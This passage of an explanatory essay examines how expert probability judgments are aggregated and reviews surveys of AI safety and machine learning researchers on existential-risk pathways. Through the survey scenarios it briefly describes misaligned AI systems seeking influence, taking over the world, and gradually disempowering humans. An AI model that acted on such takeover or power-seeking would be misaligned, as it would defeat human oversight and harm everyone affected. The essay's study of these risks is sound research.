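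The analyst then calculates two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. An overconfident expert whose 20 true answers split five, five, five and five scores only about 0.0001. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving enormous ones. The two scores determine the weight:

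weight = statistical accuracy × information (or zero, if accuracy is below a cutoff)

The analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1, then takes a weighted mean of the experts' distributions. Many experts may end up with almost no influence. If the experts who said 1% and 20% earned equal weight and the other three earned none, the panel's estimate would be 10.5%.

Beard and colleagues report that this approach has beaten simple averaging in multiple studies. But they consider it a poor fit for existential risk, because nobody can test how well experts predict a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. They suggest that testing experts on short-range AI milestones might serve as a substitute.

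Such milestones would test only part of what the experts need to know. Someone who accurately predicts next year's AI systems may have no idea whether a government would still answer to its citizens once AI did most of the work. Morgan cautions that the more an outcome depends on individual and social behaviour, the more one should ask whether anyone has expertise in predicting it. Most pathways depend heavily on such behaviour. Weighting experts by their milestone predictions would therefore favour people who understand how a pathway starts, but who may be no better than anyone else at judging how it ends.

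### Measuring disagreement

A single figure doesn't show how far apart the experts are, so organisers usually also report a measure of spread. Two common measures are the interquartile range and the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the answers and their mean. One can make a panel look largely in agreement while the other makes the same panel look divided.

Imagine a panel that consists of six equally large camps, each of which gives 100% to a different scenario. For any one scenario, a sixth of the experts answer 100% and the rest answer 0%, so the mean is 16.7%. The experts who answered 100% are 83.3 points from the mean, and the others are 16.7 points from it:

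mean absolute deviation = (1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) = 13.9 + 13.9 = 27.8 points

About 83% of the answers (five-sixths) are zeros, so the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 0% and the interquartile range is zero. Someone who saw only that range might conclude that the experts agreed perfectly, even though each camp is certain of a different scenario.

This table compares the six camps with two other panels, again for one scenario:

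| Answers | Mean | Median | Interquartile range | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixth say 100%, the rest say 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0 points | 27.8 points |
| Everyone says 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Half say 22.2%, half say 77.8% | 50% | 50% | 55.6 points | 27.8 points |

The first two panels have the same mean and interquartile range, although the first is split into camps and the second is unanimous. Their mean absolute deviations differ, but this measure is the same for the first and third panels, which disagree in very different ways. Organisers therefore need to report several measures and, preferably, show the full distribution of answers in a simple chart, which would make the six camps obvious.

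Even a full chart for each scenario doesn't show how answers about different scenarios are related, such as whether the people who give war a high share also agree about takeover. To find the camps, a researcher has to compare each expert's whole set of shares with everyone else's.

Measuring disagreement in percentage points can also hide differences over small risks. Estimates of 0.1% and 1% are less than a point apart, but one is ten times the other. Estimates of 50% and 60% are ten points apart but would probably lead to much the same policy. Reporting ratios as well as differences is therefore helpful for estimates of total risk.

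Words such as "likely" can hide disagreement because people use them for very different probabilities. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board attached numbers to terms proposed for cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000, and some members' numbers for "likely" overlapped with others' numbers for "not likely". A panel of AI researchers could similarly agree that a takeover was "unlikely" and still disagree enormously about the risk.

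### Should anyone average different causal models?

Morgan, who has run elicitations on climate change and other subjects, thinks that combining experts' answers usually isn't sensible. He prefers to display the range of judgements. If experts have very different models of how something works, he says, the combined distribution may not represent what any of them believes.

Suppose one expert gives takeover a 90% share because they expect training to produce systems that seek power, and another gives it 10% because they expect AI to remain obedient while people lose their jobs and political influence. The mean is 50%, but neither expert considers takeover and other pathways equally likely. Reporting 50% would also hide the most useful finding, that the experts disagree about what training produces.

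Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, objected that the proportion of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. This is especially clear when organisers choose the panel. Morgan selects people who represent all the major perspectives in a field, rather than a representative sample. If he invited two more supporters of one theory, the mean would move towards that theory even though nobody had learned anything about the world.

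The standard reply is that someone still has to make a decision. *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, a paper on statistical decisions, says that a decision-maker who consults several experts must form a single distribution to do a formal analysis. Clemen and Winkler (1999) likewise treat combination as a way to summarise information for decision-makers, though they think no single process is best in all circumstances. A government with one safety budget can't fully follow both experts' theories, so however it spends the money, it will give some weight to each.

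The reply is consistent with Morgan's point that the average may match no panel member's view. An outsider who can't tell which of the two experts is right could reasonably give takeover a 50% share, even though both experts would reject that figure. But the 50% is the outsider's judgement, and describing it as what experts think would be misleading.

Decision-makers can also check what each expert's view would imply before combining the judgements. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, recommends this when judgements vary, and suggests that large differences can be useful because they may reveal different schools of thought. Suppose a government would introduce a costly safety rule if the risk of catastrophe exceeded some threshold, and its advisers are the five experts who gave estimates from 0.1% to 50%. If the threshold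 is 0.05%, every estimate exceeds it, so the government doesn't need an average. If the threshold is 10%, only two of the five estimates exceed it. The mean of 15.2% would justify the rule, but the median and the geometric mean of odds would not. The government would then need to defend its choice of average, because it would determine the policy.

### Consensus, stability and a precise average

Consensus means that experts give similar answers. Organisers of Delphi studies often set a threshold for this, such as the percentage of the panel that must agree. Stability means that the answers have stopped changing between rounds. An average is precise if another sample of experts from the same population would probably produce a similar one.

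A panel can have stability and a precise average without any consensus. Suppose the six camps contain 100 experts each, drawn at random from a much larger field, and that nobody changes their answer in a second round. The panel is perfectly stable. For each scenario, the standard deviation, another measure of spread, is 37.3 points. The usual measure of an average's precision is its standard error:

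standard error = standard deviation / √n = 37.3 / √600 ≈ 1.5 points

The 95% confidence interval for the mean therefore runs from about 14% to 20%. Surveying more experts would narrow this interval even if they disagreed just as much, because its width reflects how precisely the researchers have estimated the mean.

A panel can also agree on an answer that isn't stable. Everyone might say 10% in the first round and 30% in the second, after reading a persuasive argument. It would then be unwise to treat the 30% as settled before seeing whether another argument moves them again. Organisers should also check individual answers, because people can change their minds without changing the summary. For example, if the half of a panel that said 20% swapped positions with the half that said 80%, every summary figure would stay the same.

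The literature on aggregation sometimes uses "consensus" for a distribution that an analyst has calculated, which makes it easier to confuse with agreement among experts. McAndrew distinguishes building such a distribution to represent experts' collective uncertainty from combining forecasts to make them more accurate. Analysts can test accuracy against outcomes, but they usually judge a consensus distribution by qualitative standards. Neither exercise requires the experts to agree. Cooke (2007) thinks they typically won't, because people consult experts when the science is uncertain. In Cooke's view, experts come to agree through the scientific method itself.

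## Which pathways do AI safety researchers think most likely?

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios was responsible (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists only one other survey of AI safety and governance experts, which measured how large they thought the risk was. Nobody seems to have asked these researchers the 2020 question again, so the most direct evidence of which pathways they find likely dates from more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

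### What the 2020 survey asked

Clarke and colleagues invited 135 researchers, and 75 replied. The invitations went to people at leading organisations in the field, such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and to some independent researchers.

The survey used Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That included cases where:

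- AI directly causes the catastrophe
- AI is a significant risk factor, and the catastrophe would not have happened without it
- humanity survives, but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential

Respondents divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what we value. |
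| Christiano's Part II | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The systems eventually fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. |
| Christiano's Part I | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future. |
| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, who cause the catastrophe with their own weapons. |
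| Misuse | One or more people intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe. |
| Other | Anything else. |

Clarke and colleagues chose the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions. To limit double counting, they excluded from Part I any case in which "Superintelligence" or Part II also happened, and excluded from misuse anything done in a war that AI had brought about. They also told respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

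### No clear favourite

| Measure | Each of the five scenarios | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% to 12.5% | 20% |
| Mean | 15% to 18% | 25% |

Across all six options, interquartile ranges ran from 15 to 31 percentage points and mean absolute deviations from 9 to 18 points. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent.

Although the medians for the five scenarios are close together, most respondents did not think the scenarios about equally likely. An even split across all six options would give each about 17%, but 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and 51% did so for at least two. Nearly two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three.

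Similar medians can come from people with strong and conflicting opinions. Suppose six researchers each have a different favourite among the six options, and each gives their favourite 50% and the other five 10% each. Every option then has a median of 10%, although every researcher thinks one option is five times as likely as any other.

Medians of shares don't have to add up to 100%. They add up to 60% in this example and to between 70% and 82.5% in the real survey.

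Respondents' estimates varied considerably. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, for example, a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and a quarter gave 20% or more. The mean absolute deviation was 13 percentage points, which is large given a mean of about 16%, but less than half the 28 points that six completely polarised camps would produce.

Some of this variation may be guesswork. Respondents rated their confidence from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as probabilities for a fair dice), and the median rating was 2. Someone with so little confidence might well have given war 5% one week and 15% the next. Because respondents answered only once, it isn't possible to separate such noise from lasting disagreement.

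The researchers also showed little sign of belonging to clear schools of thought. Clarke found only weak correlations between the probabilities that respondents gave to different scenarios, though he noted that they might have been stronger without the one-hour rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the unpublished full paper, reports that people tended to worry slightly more about scenarios close to their own work. Those in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while those in technical work gave more to AI that pursues the wrong goals. The gap appeared to be roughly 10% versus 15%, which is small compared with the differences between individuals.

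### The result depends on how you group the scenarios

In "Superintelligence" and the two Christiano scenarios, powerful, misaligned AI systems come to control the future. The median respondent gave these three a combined 50%. On average, war and misuse together received about 26%, and "other" received the rest.

If the survey had offered misaligned AI as one option, it would therefore have been the clear favourite. It looked no more likely than war only because it came in three versions. (This is another case of medians behaving strangely. The three separate medians add up to at most 37.5%, but the median of each person's total for the three is 50%.)

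The researchers disagreed about how misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe, but as a group they attributed about half of the risk to misaligned AI. That estimate could help someone decide how much to spend on preventing misalignment in general. It would be less useful for choosing between research on a single system that improves itself very quickly and research on many systems that slowly gain influence.

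In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the classic "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that this doesn't necessarily mean respondents had become more sceptical about its premises, such as a very rapid increase in AI's abilities. Respondents might instead have come to think that some other catastrophe would probably happen first.

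### Total risk, and who answered

The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe at any point in time. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%. According to Astral Codex Ten, individual estimates for any point in time ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

Rob Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results*, from around the same time, reports much higher estimates from 44 people working on long-term AI risk. Their median estimate of the risk from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended was 30%, and the mean was about 40%. This is odd because the question excluded most misuse, and a narrower risk should be smaller.

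One of the organisers of the 2020 survey suggested that the difference was partly due to who had answered. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 out of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 out of 43 in the 2020 survey. MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% in Bensinger's survey. But the mean was still about 28% when Bensinger left out MIRI staff and everyone who had not named an employer, so MIRI staff can't explain the whole difference.

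Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, also criticised the multiple-choice scale that the 2020 survey used for total risk. It offered 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have suggested to respondents that low answers were normal. This criticism applies to the 10% median, not to the shares for each scenario. The shortage of MIRI staff among respondents could have affected the shares too. MIRI is the organisation most closely associated with the "Superintelligence" scenario, which might have received a larger share if more MIRI researchers had answered.

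### Criticisms of the 2020 survey

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined a catastrophe "due to AI" broadly enough to include some that happen because there is too *little* AI. A reader commenting on the survey gave the example of a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented, had anyone built one. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. They guessed that most participants had not thought of them. However, one participant, Daniel Filan, remembered being unsure whether to count them.

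Another reader objected that combining too much AI and too little AI in one question made the answer useless for deciding what to do. The organisers replied that different decisions about AI could have prevented the catastrophe in both cases, and that they had wanted to learn what researchers thought would go wrong, not what would help.

That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it still leaves a problem when comparing respondents. The war scenario requires AI to have made the war worse, so a war that AI failed to prevent would presumably belong under "other". Two researchers with identical expectations could have given "other" quite different shares if only one of them counted such wars.

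The scenarios also overlap despite the exclusion rules, which don't cover a war that ends in an AI takeover. The organisers acknowledged the overlap and advised readers to treat the results only as "signposts".

In 2023, Maxime Riche used the survey results to compare fields of research. He matched the scenarios to fields and calculated that work to improve cooperation, which might prevent wars, would address a problem about half as important as the hardest part of AI alignment. Clarke doubted that the results could support this calculation, because the respondents were uncertain and the scenarios overlapped. He added that work in one field could affect several scenarios, since better cooperation could make both war and misalignment less likely.

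Riche replied that uncertainty was a reason to fund a variety of work, and that the three misalignment scenarios did not seem to overlap very much with the two human ones. He has a point about the overlap, since confusion between "Superintelligence" and Part II would change their individual shares but not their combined total. The 50% for misaligned AI is therefore probably more reliable than the figures that add up to it. But Clarke's objection about fields still holds, because even perfectly accurate shares would not show how much any piece of work reduces the risk.

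"Other" had the highest median of the six options, at 20%, which suggests that the list left out scenarios that many researchers considered important. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of these scenarios had no public write-up at the time. But at least a few were variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so the median doesn't mean that researchers put 20% on completely different pathways.

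Clarke and colleagues saw the large "other" share as a reason to look for new scenarios and to examine the neglected ones. They noted that "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the rest, almost all of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Researchers have since done some of this work, including Kulveit and colleagues, who published their account of gradual disempowerment in 2025. A respondent in 2020 who feared something similar would have had to choose between Part I and "other".

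### What researchers said later

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) comes closest to repeating the question. Its author interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, asking them for the most likely way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The most common answer was takeover by misaligned AI. Seven accepted that scenario to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight were not necessarily undecided, because not every interview covered every topic.

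One of the two who rejected it, Alex Turner, argued that the story depends on AI systems misinterpreting what people ask for, like a genie that grants wishes too literally. Language models had turned out to be good at inferring what people meant from a few words. He still thought an AI might take over, but only because a human had told it to, which would probably have counted as misuse in the 2020 survey.

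Nora Belrose put the probability of an AI takeover at about 1%. She was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power in a few hands, which she estimated at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield described a scenario in which people build AI into banking, law and other institutions but can't trust it to follow social and legal rules. They then stop trusting the institutions too, and the economy breaks down in a way that is very hard to reverse.

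Filan's own best guess was that AI systems would come to run an economy that barely needed people. Eventually it would stop making sense for humans to be in charge, and they would end up with something like a wildlife preserve ("We get Australia"). It isn't obvious where this scenario belongs on the 2020 list, because humans lose control to AI systems whose goals don't quite match theirs, but not necessarily through an attack or a collapse.

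Many of the interviewees had no definite story. The interviewer often had to push them for a plausible example, and four leaned strongly towards thinking that the real chain of events would be too complicated for any simple story to capture. Richard Ngo expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur. If researchers felt the same way in 2020, that would help explain both their low confidence and the popularity of "other".

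The numbers from these interviews are weak evidence of how common each view is, because the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, could not get anyone from MIRI, and spoke only to people who already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave, which the 2020 survey mostly did not collect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a later survey designed to measure how convincing experts find various threat models. That is also a different question from which threat model they think most likely, since someone can find several convincing without having decided between them.

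Language models' answers are much more uniform than researchers'. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models to choose the most likely primary cause of an AI catastrophe from four options: loss of control over AI, competitive pressures, organisational failures and malicious use. Loss of control accounted for 88% of the answers and competitive pressures for 10%.

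Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, because they probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans. Asking for only the most likely cause also exaggerates the agreement. If all 241 models had given loss of control a 40% probability and the other three causes 20% each, 100% of them would have named loss of control, even though each gave the other causes a combined 60%.

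### The 2026 Summit survey

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed people who were going to attend. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

The attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the interquartile range was 14% to 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers could include other causes, although the rest of the survey was mainly about AI.

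This median is two and a half times the 10% from 2020, but that doesn't show that researchers have become more worried, because the two surveys had different respondents and covered different outcomes over different periods. The attendees also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One would not have counted a future in which AI systems were in charge but human preferences still had a major influence. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be a bad outcome.

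The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various dangers, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). They did not ask which pathway was most likely. AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less work.

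This is not evidence that the attendees considered a human takeover more likely than an AI takeover, because their answers could also reflect how neglected each problem was. Someone who thinks misaligned AI would be responsible for 60% of catastrophes and human power grabs for 20% could sensibly want the next few researchers to work on power grabs if nine out of ten already work on misalignment. One attendee said their answers focused mainly on which problems were most neglected. Another wanted less work on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas the danger of an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies.

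The average for misaligned takeover also combines two groups that disagree. The survey asked when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, meaning AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Attendees who answered 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who gave a later date leaned substantially towards less. People with earlier dates also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Perhaps those who expect AGI soon doubt that researchers will solve alignment in time. Or they might agree with the others about the danger but think the work is more urgent.

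### Did the Summit shape its own survey?

One critic of the sample said that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another critic named several groups with different views, including MIRI, academic machine learning researchers, and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee judged that about half of the groups he named were decently represented. The second critic also thought that averaging everyone at such a large gathering mixed real leaders with people who had much less influence.

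The organisers noted that their results probably over-represented people already worried about existential risk, as one would expect at an event on the subject. Publishing only the answers of those who consented added a further bias.

The first critic also complained that the organisers had primed the attendees before polling them. The reading list they circulated before the event included memos by prominent people arguing for more work on AI-enabled human takeovers. The organisers then presented the poll results as the view of the field's leaders.

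The organisers agreed that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had emphasised this risk, and that some people had answered after reading them. But they thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied. They soon began ranking the memos by attendees' votes, so those memos' popularity partly reflected what attendees already believed. They also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though they lacked complete data on this.

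Comparing the answers of people who responded before reading the memos with those of people who responded after would help show whether the memos primed them. Until someone does that, the enthusiasm for work on human takeovers is weak evidence of what AI safety researchers in general want. Priming is a less plausible explanation for the split over misaligned takeover, since attendees who expected AGI early and those who expected it late had access to the same memos.

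## Do other AI researchers see the same dangers?

Most of the people who answered the 2020 survey or attended the 2026 Summit had chosen to work on existential risk, unlike most AI researchers. AI Impacts has surveyed this wider group four times since 2016 by writing to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Its surveys are good evidence of how large these researchers think the risk is, but contain much less about which pathways the researchers have in mind.

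### The latest survey

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. The results came out in September 2026 but don't reflect anything that has happened in AI since the survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how the survey was done. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

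Respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Among the 1,489 people who answered across three versions of the question, 51% put the probability at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The safety researchers' median in 2020 was also 10%. The match doesn't show that the two groups agree, because the surveys were more than four years apart and defined the outcome differently. But it does make it hard to argue that only people who work on existential risk take the risk seriously.

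The 2024 respondents were divided about how fast AI should develop. Portfolio reports that 34% would feel most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 29% if it continued at its current speed, and 34% if it developed more slowly.

### How the wording changes the answer

The 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts randomly gave each of them one of three direct questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

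| What would cause it | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The first two results are consistent. The first question covers a catastrophe at any time and the second covers only the next century, so the second estimate should be no higher than the first.

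The third result is strange because its median, 10%, is twice the 5% median for a catastrophe from AI by any route. Losing control of AI is only one of those routes, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Dividing the first median by the second would attribute an impossible 200% of the risk to loss of control.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain this. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine, in the same way that splitting a pathway into parts tends to raise the total probability people give it. Or respondents may have read "inability to control" very broadly, since almost any permanent disempowerment by AI involves losing control of something. Either way, subtracting one answer from the other doesn't show how much risk these respondents attribute to misuse or war.

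Everyone also received a fourth question, about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2023, the same as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported for the first survey.

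Wording had a far larger effect on when respondents expected AI to surpass people. In 2024, they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2098. HLMI is defined by tasks, and an occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. According to Portfolio, the organisers aren't sure why they are 56 years apart, though differences in definitions and framing may explain some of the gap.

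By comparison, medians of 5% and 10% look fairly stable, which is some evidence that the extinction figures aren't the result of one odd phrase. They could still be inaccurate, because respondents could misjudge an unprecedented event similarly whatever the wording.

The median for the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this probably wasn't a large change of opinion, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People like round numbers, so if 49% of respondents say 10% or more and most of the others say 5% or less, the median will be about 5%, and it will jump to 10% if a few people raise their answers. The survey was already close to that point in 2023, when AI Impacts reported that between a third and a half of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the question.

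### Which dangers concern them?

None of these questions asks respondents to divide the risk among pathways, as the 2020 survey did. The nearest thing is a list of eleven scenarios, plus "other". Respondents rated how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These are some of the 2024 results:

| Scenario | Share who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
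| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools (such as engineered viruses), authoritarian rulers control their populations, or inequality grows | 69% to 72% each |
| Powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Many more of these researchers worry about misuse by dangerous groups than about AI with the wrong goals. The safety researchers of 2020 attributed about half of the risk to misaligned AI and only about a quarter to war and misuse, so at first sight the two groups seem to have different threat models.

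But the two surveys measure different things. Concern can reflect how likely a scenario is, how bad it would be, how soon it might happen, or how little anyone is doing about it. A researcher might think that AI will almost certainly help someone release a dangerous virus in the next thirty years, and that this might kill a million people but humanity would recover. The same researcher might give misaligned AI a 5% chance of causing extinction. They might well rate the virus as the greater concern, even if they think only misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

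Many of the scenarios would not be existential catastrophes without further steps. Deepfakes can't permanently ruin humanity's prospects by themselves, though they could contribute to the kind of accumulating breakdown that Kasirzadeh describes. Respondents weren't asked whether they had such a chain of events in mind, and the ratings don't show whether they expected an authoritarian regime to be permanent.

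The list is better evidence of what researchers take seriously. In 2023, at least a third of respondents thought every scenario, including "other", deserved substantial or extreme concern. This suggests more agreement on which dangers are possible than on which is most likely.

In 2016, AI Impacts also asked respondents whether the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, was broadly correct. Only 29% gave it more than a 60% chance of being so, while 50% gave it 40% or less. Yudkowsky and Bostrom's classic account depends on an intelligence explosion, but Christiano's scenarios and gradual disempowerment don't, so someone could reject the argument and still expect a catastrophe.

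Researchers apparently still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, when it might happen and how dangerous it would be, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Another third found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. The poll can't show a trend from 2016, because it was small and asked how plausible the danger was rather than how likely.

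### Does the survey put extinction into people's heads?

In *Scientific American* in 2024, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticised the framing of the 2023 survey. He thought many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared an existential catastrophe. He also pointed out that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every AI researcher expects.

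The complaint about HLMI applies to the question about "extremely bad" outcomes but not to the three direct questions, which mention only future advances or future advanced systems. A respondent who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer 0% to those. The median answers to the direct questions were at least as high, so the assumption about HLMI can't have produced the result.

His broader complaint is harder to dismiss. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues make a similar one in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They say that AI Impacts treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In summer 2024, they asked researchers an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

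Only 3% of those who answered gave existential risk as their main worry. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), inappropriate use (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology.

Both surveys could be right. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction eventually and a 100% chance of spreading lies next year might name the lies. The open question records only what people think of first, so it can't show that the other 97% consider extinction unlikely. AI Impacts' question has the opposite weakness, because even someone who never worries about extinction has to estimate its probability.

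The 3% figure is also of little use for comparing pathways, because "existential risk" describes how bad the outcome is, while most of the other categories describe causes. Another 4% of answers were about alignment and control, and 4% were about the concentration of power. Someone who wrote "terrorists with AI-designed viruses" might have been thinking of thousands of deaths or of human extinction, but the answer would probably have been categorized as malicious use either way.

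In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the organization's surveys, responds to the criticism that questions about extinction annoy respondents into quitting, leaving only the worried ones. She says that half of the respondents in 2023 rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before seeing extinction mentioned as an example, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey.

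She also worked out a worst case. If the 5% who left were the least worried people, and another 5% who skipped the later extinction question were the least worried of those remaining, the median would still be 5%.

About 95% of respondents answered one of the three direct versions of the extinction question, and 97% answered the question about extremely bad outcomes. People also mistakenly think that very few answered the extinction questions, because each respondent saw only one of the three versions.

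The worst case doesn't cover the 85% of people invited in 2023 who never replied. Grace's best defence is that the invitation hid the topic, so researchers couldn't easily decide to take part because AI worried them. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders. The organisers looked up the backgrounds of people who hadn't replied, and the journal version of the study, by Korzekwa and co-authors, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. That check is weaker because researchers from the same country and at the same career stage can differ in how much AI worries them.

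Grace thinks the survey by O'Donovan's team had a worse response rate than hers, about 4% compared with 15%, although the team's own paper gives 7.6%. The team sent 99,516 invitations. The 7.6% counts the 7,595 questionnaires that people started, while the 4% counts only the 4,260 used in the final analysis. Low response rates are normal for surveys this large, and neither rate shows which way the answers are biased.

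Her replies deal fairly well with the suspicion that the numbers came from a worried minority. They don't fully answer Dietterich, because his objection would still apply if every AI researcher had replied. Trying several wordings helps only partly, since they are all about the probability of something like extinction. To measure how much the framing matters, researchers could ask half of a sample the open question first and the other half the probability question first, then give each half the other question.

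### Are there two camps?

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looks for the beliefs behind these numbers. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he invited, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. Of the respondents, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were overstated.

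Field concluded that experts cluster into two viewpoints, one that sees AI as a "controllable tool" and one that sees it as an "uncontrollable agent". His evidence is that experts who agreed with one statement associated with a viewpoint tended to agree with others associated with it.

Correlations like these show that the statements fall into groups, but the researchers themselves may not. Suppose five researchers rate two statements from 1 to 5, "we will be able to control AI" and "catastrophic risks deserve concern". Their ratings are 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 3 and 3, 4 and 2, and 5 and 1. The correlation is −1, which is as strong as a correlation can be, but the researchers are spread evenly from one extreme to the other instead of being divided into camps.

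If three of six researchers answer 1 and 5, and the other three answer 5 and 1, the correlation is still −1, but this time there are two camps. You can tell these cases apart by looking at each person's answers. For example, you could add up how strongly each person leans towards the "agent" view and see whether the totals have two peaks with few people in between.

Many of Field's respondents seem not to fit neatly into either camp. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate them, so at least 20% apparently agreed with both. This is a sensible position, since someone who puts the risk at 2% might think it deserves attention and also think that a colleague who says 50% is exaggerating.

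The 2023 AI Impacts survey contains similar evidence. Few respondents were confident that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would turn out well or that it would turn out badly. While 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

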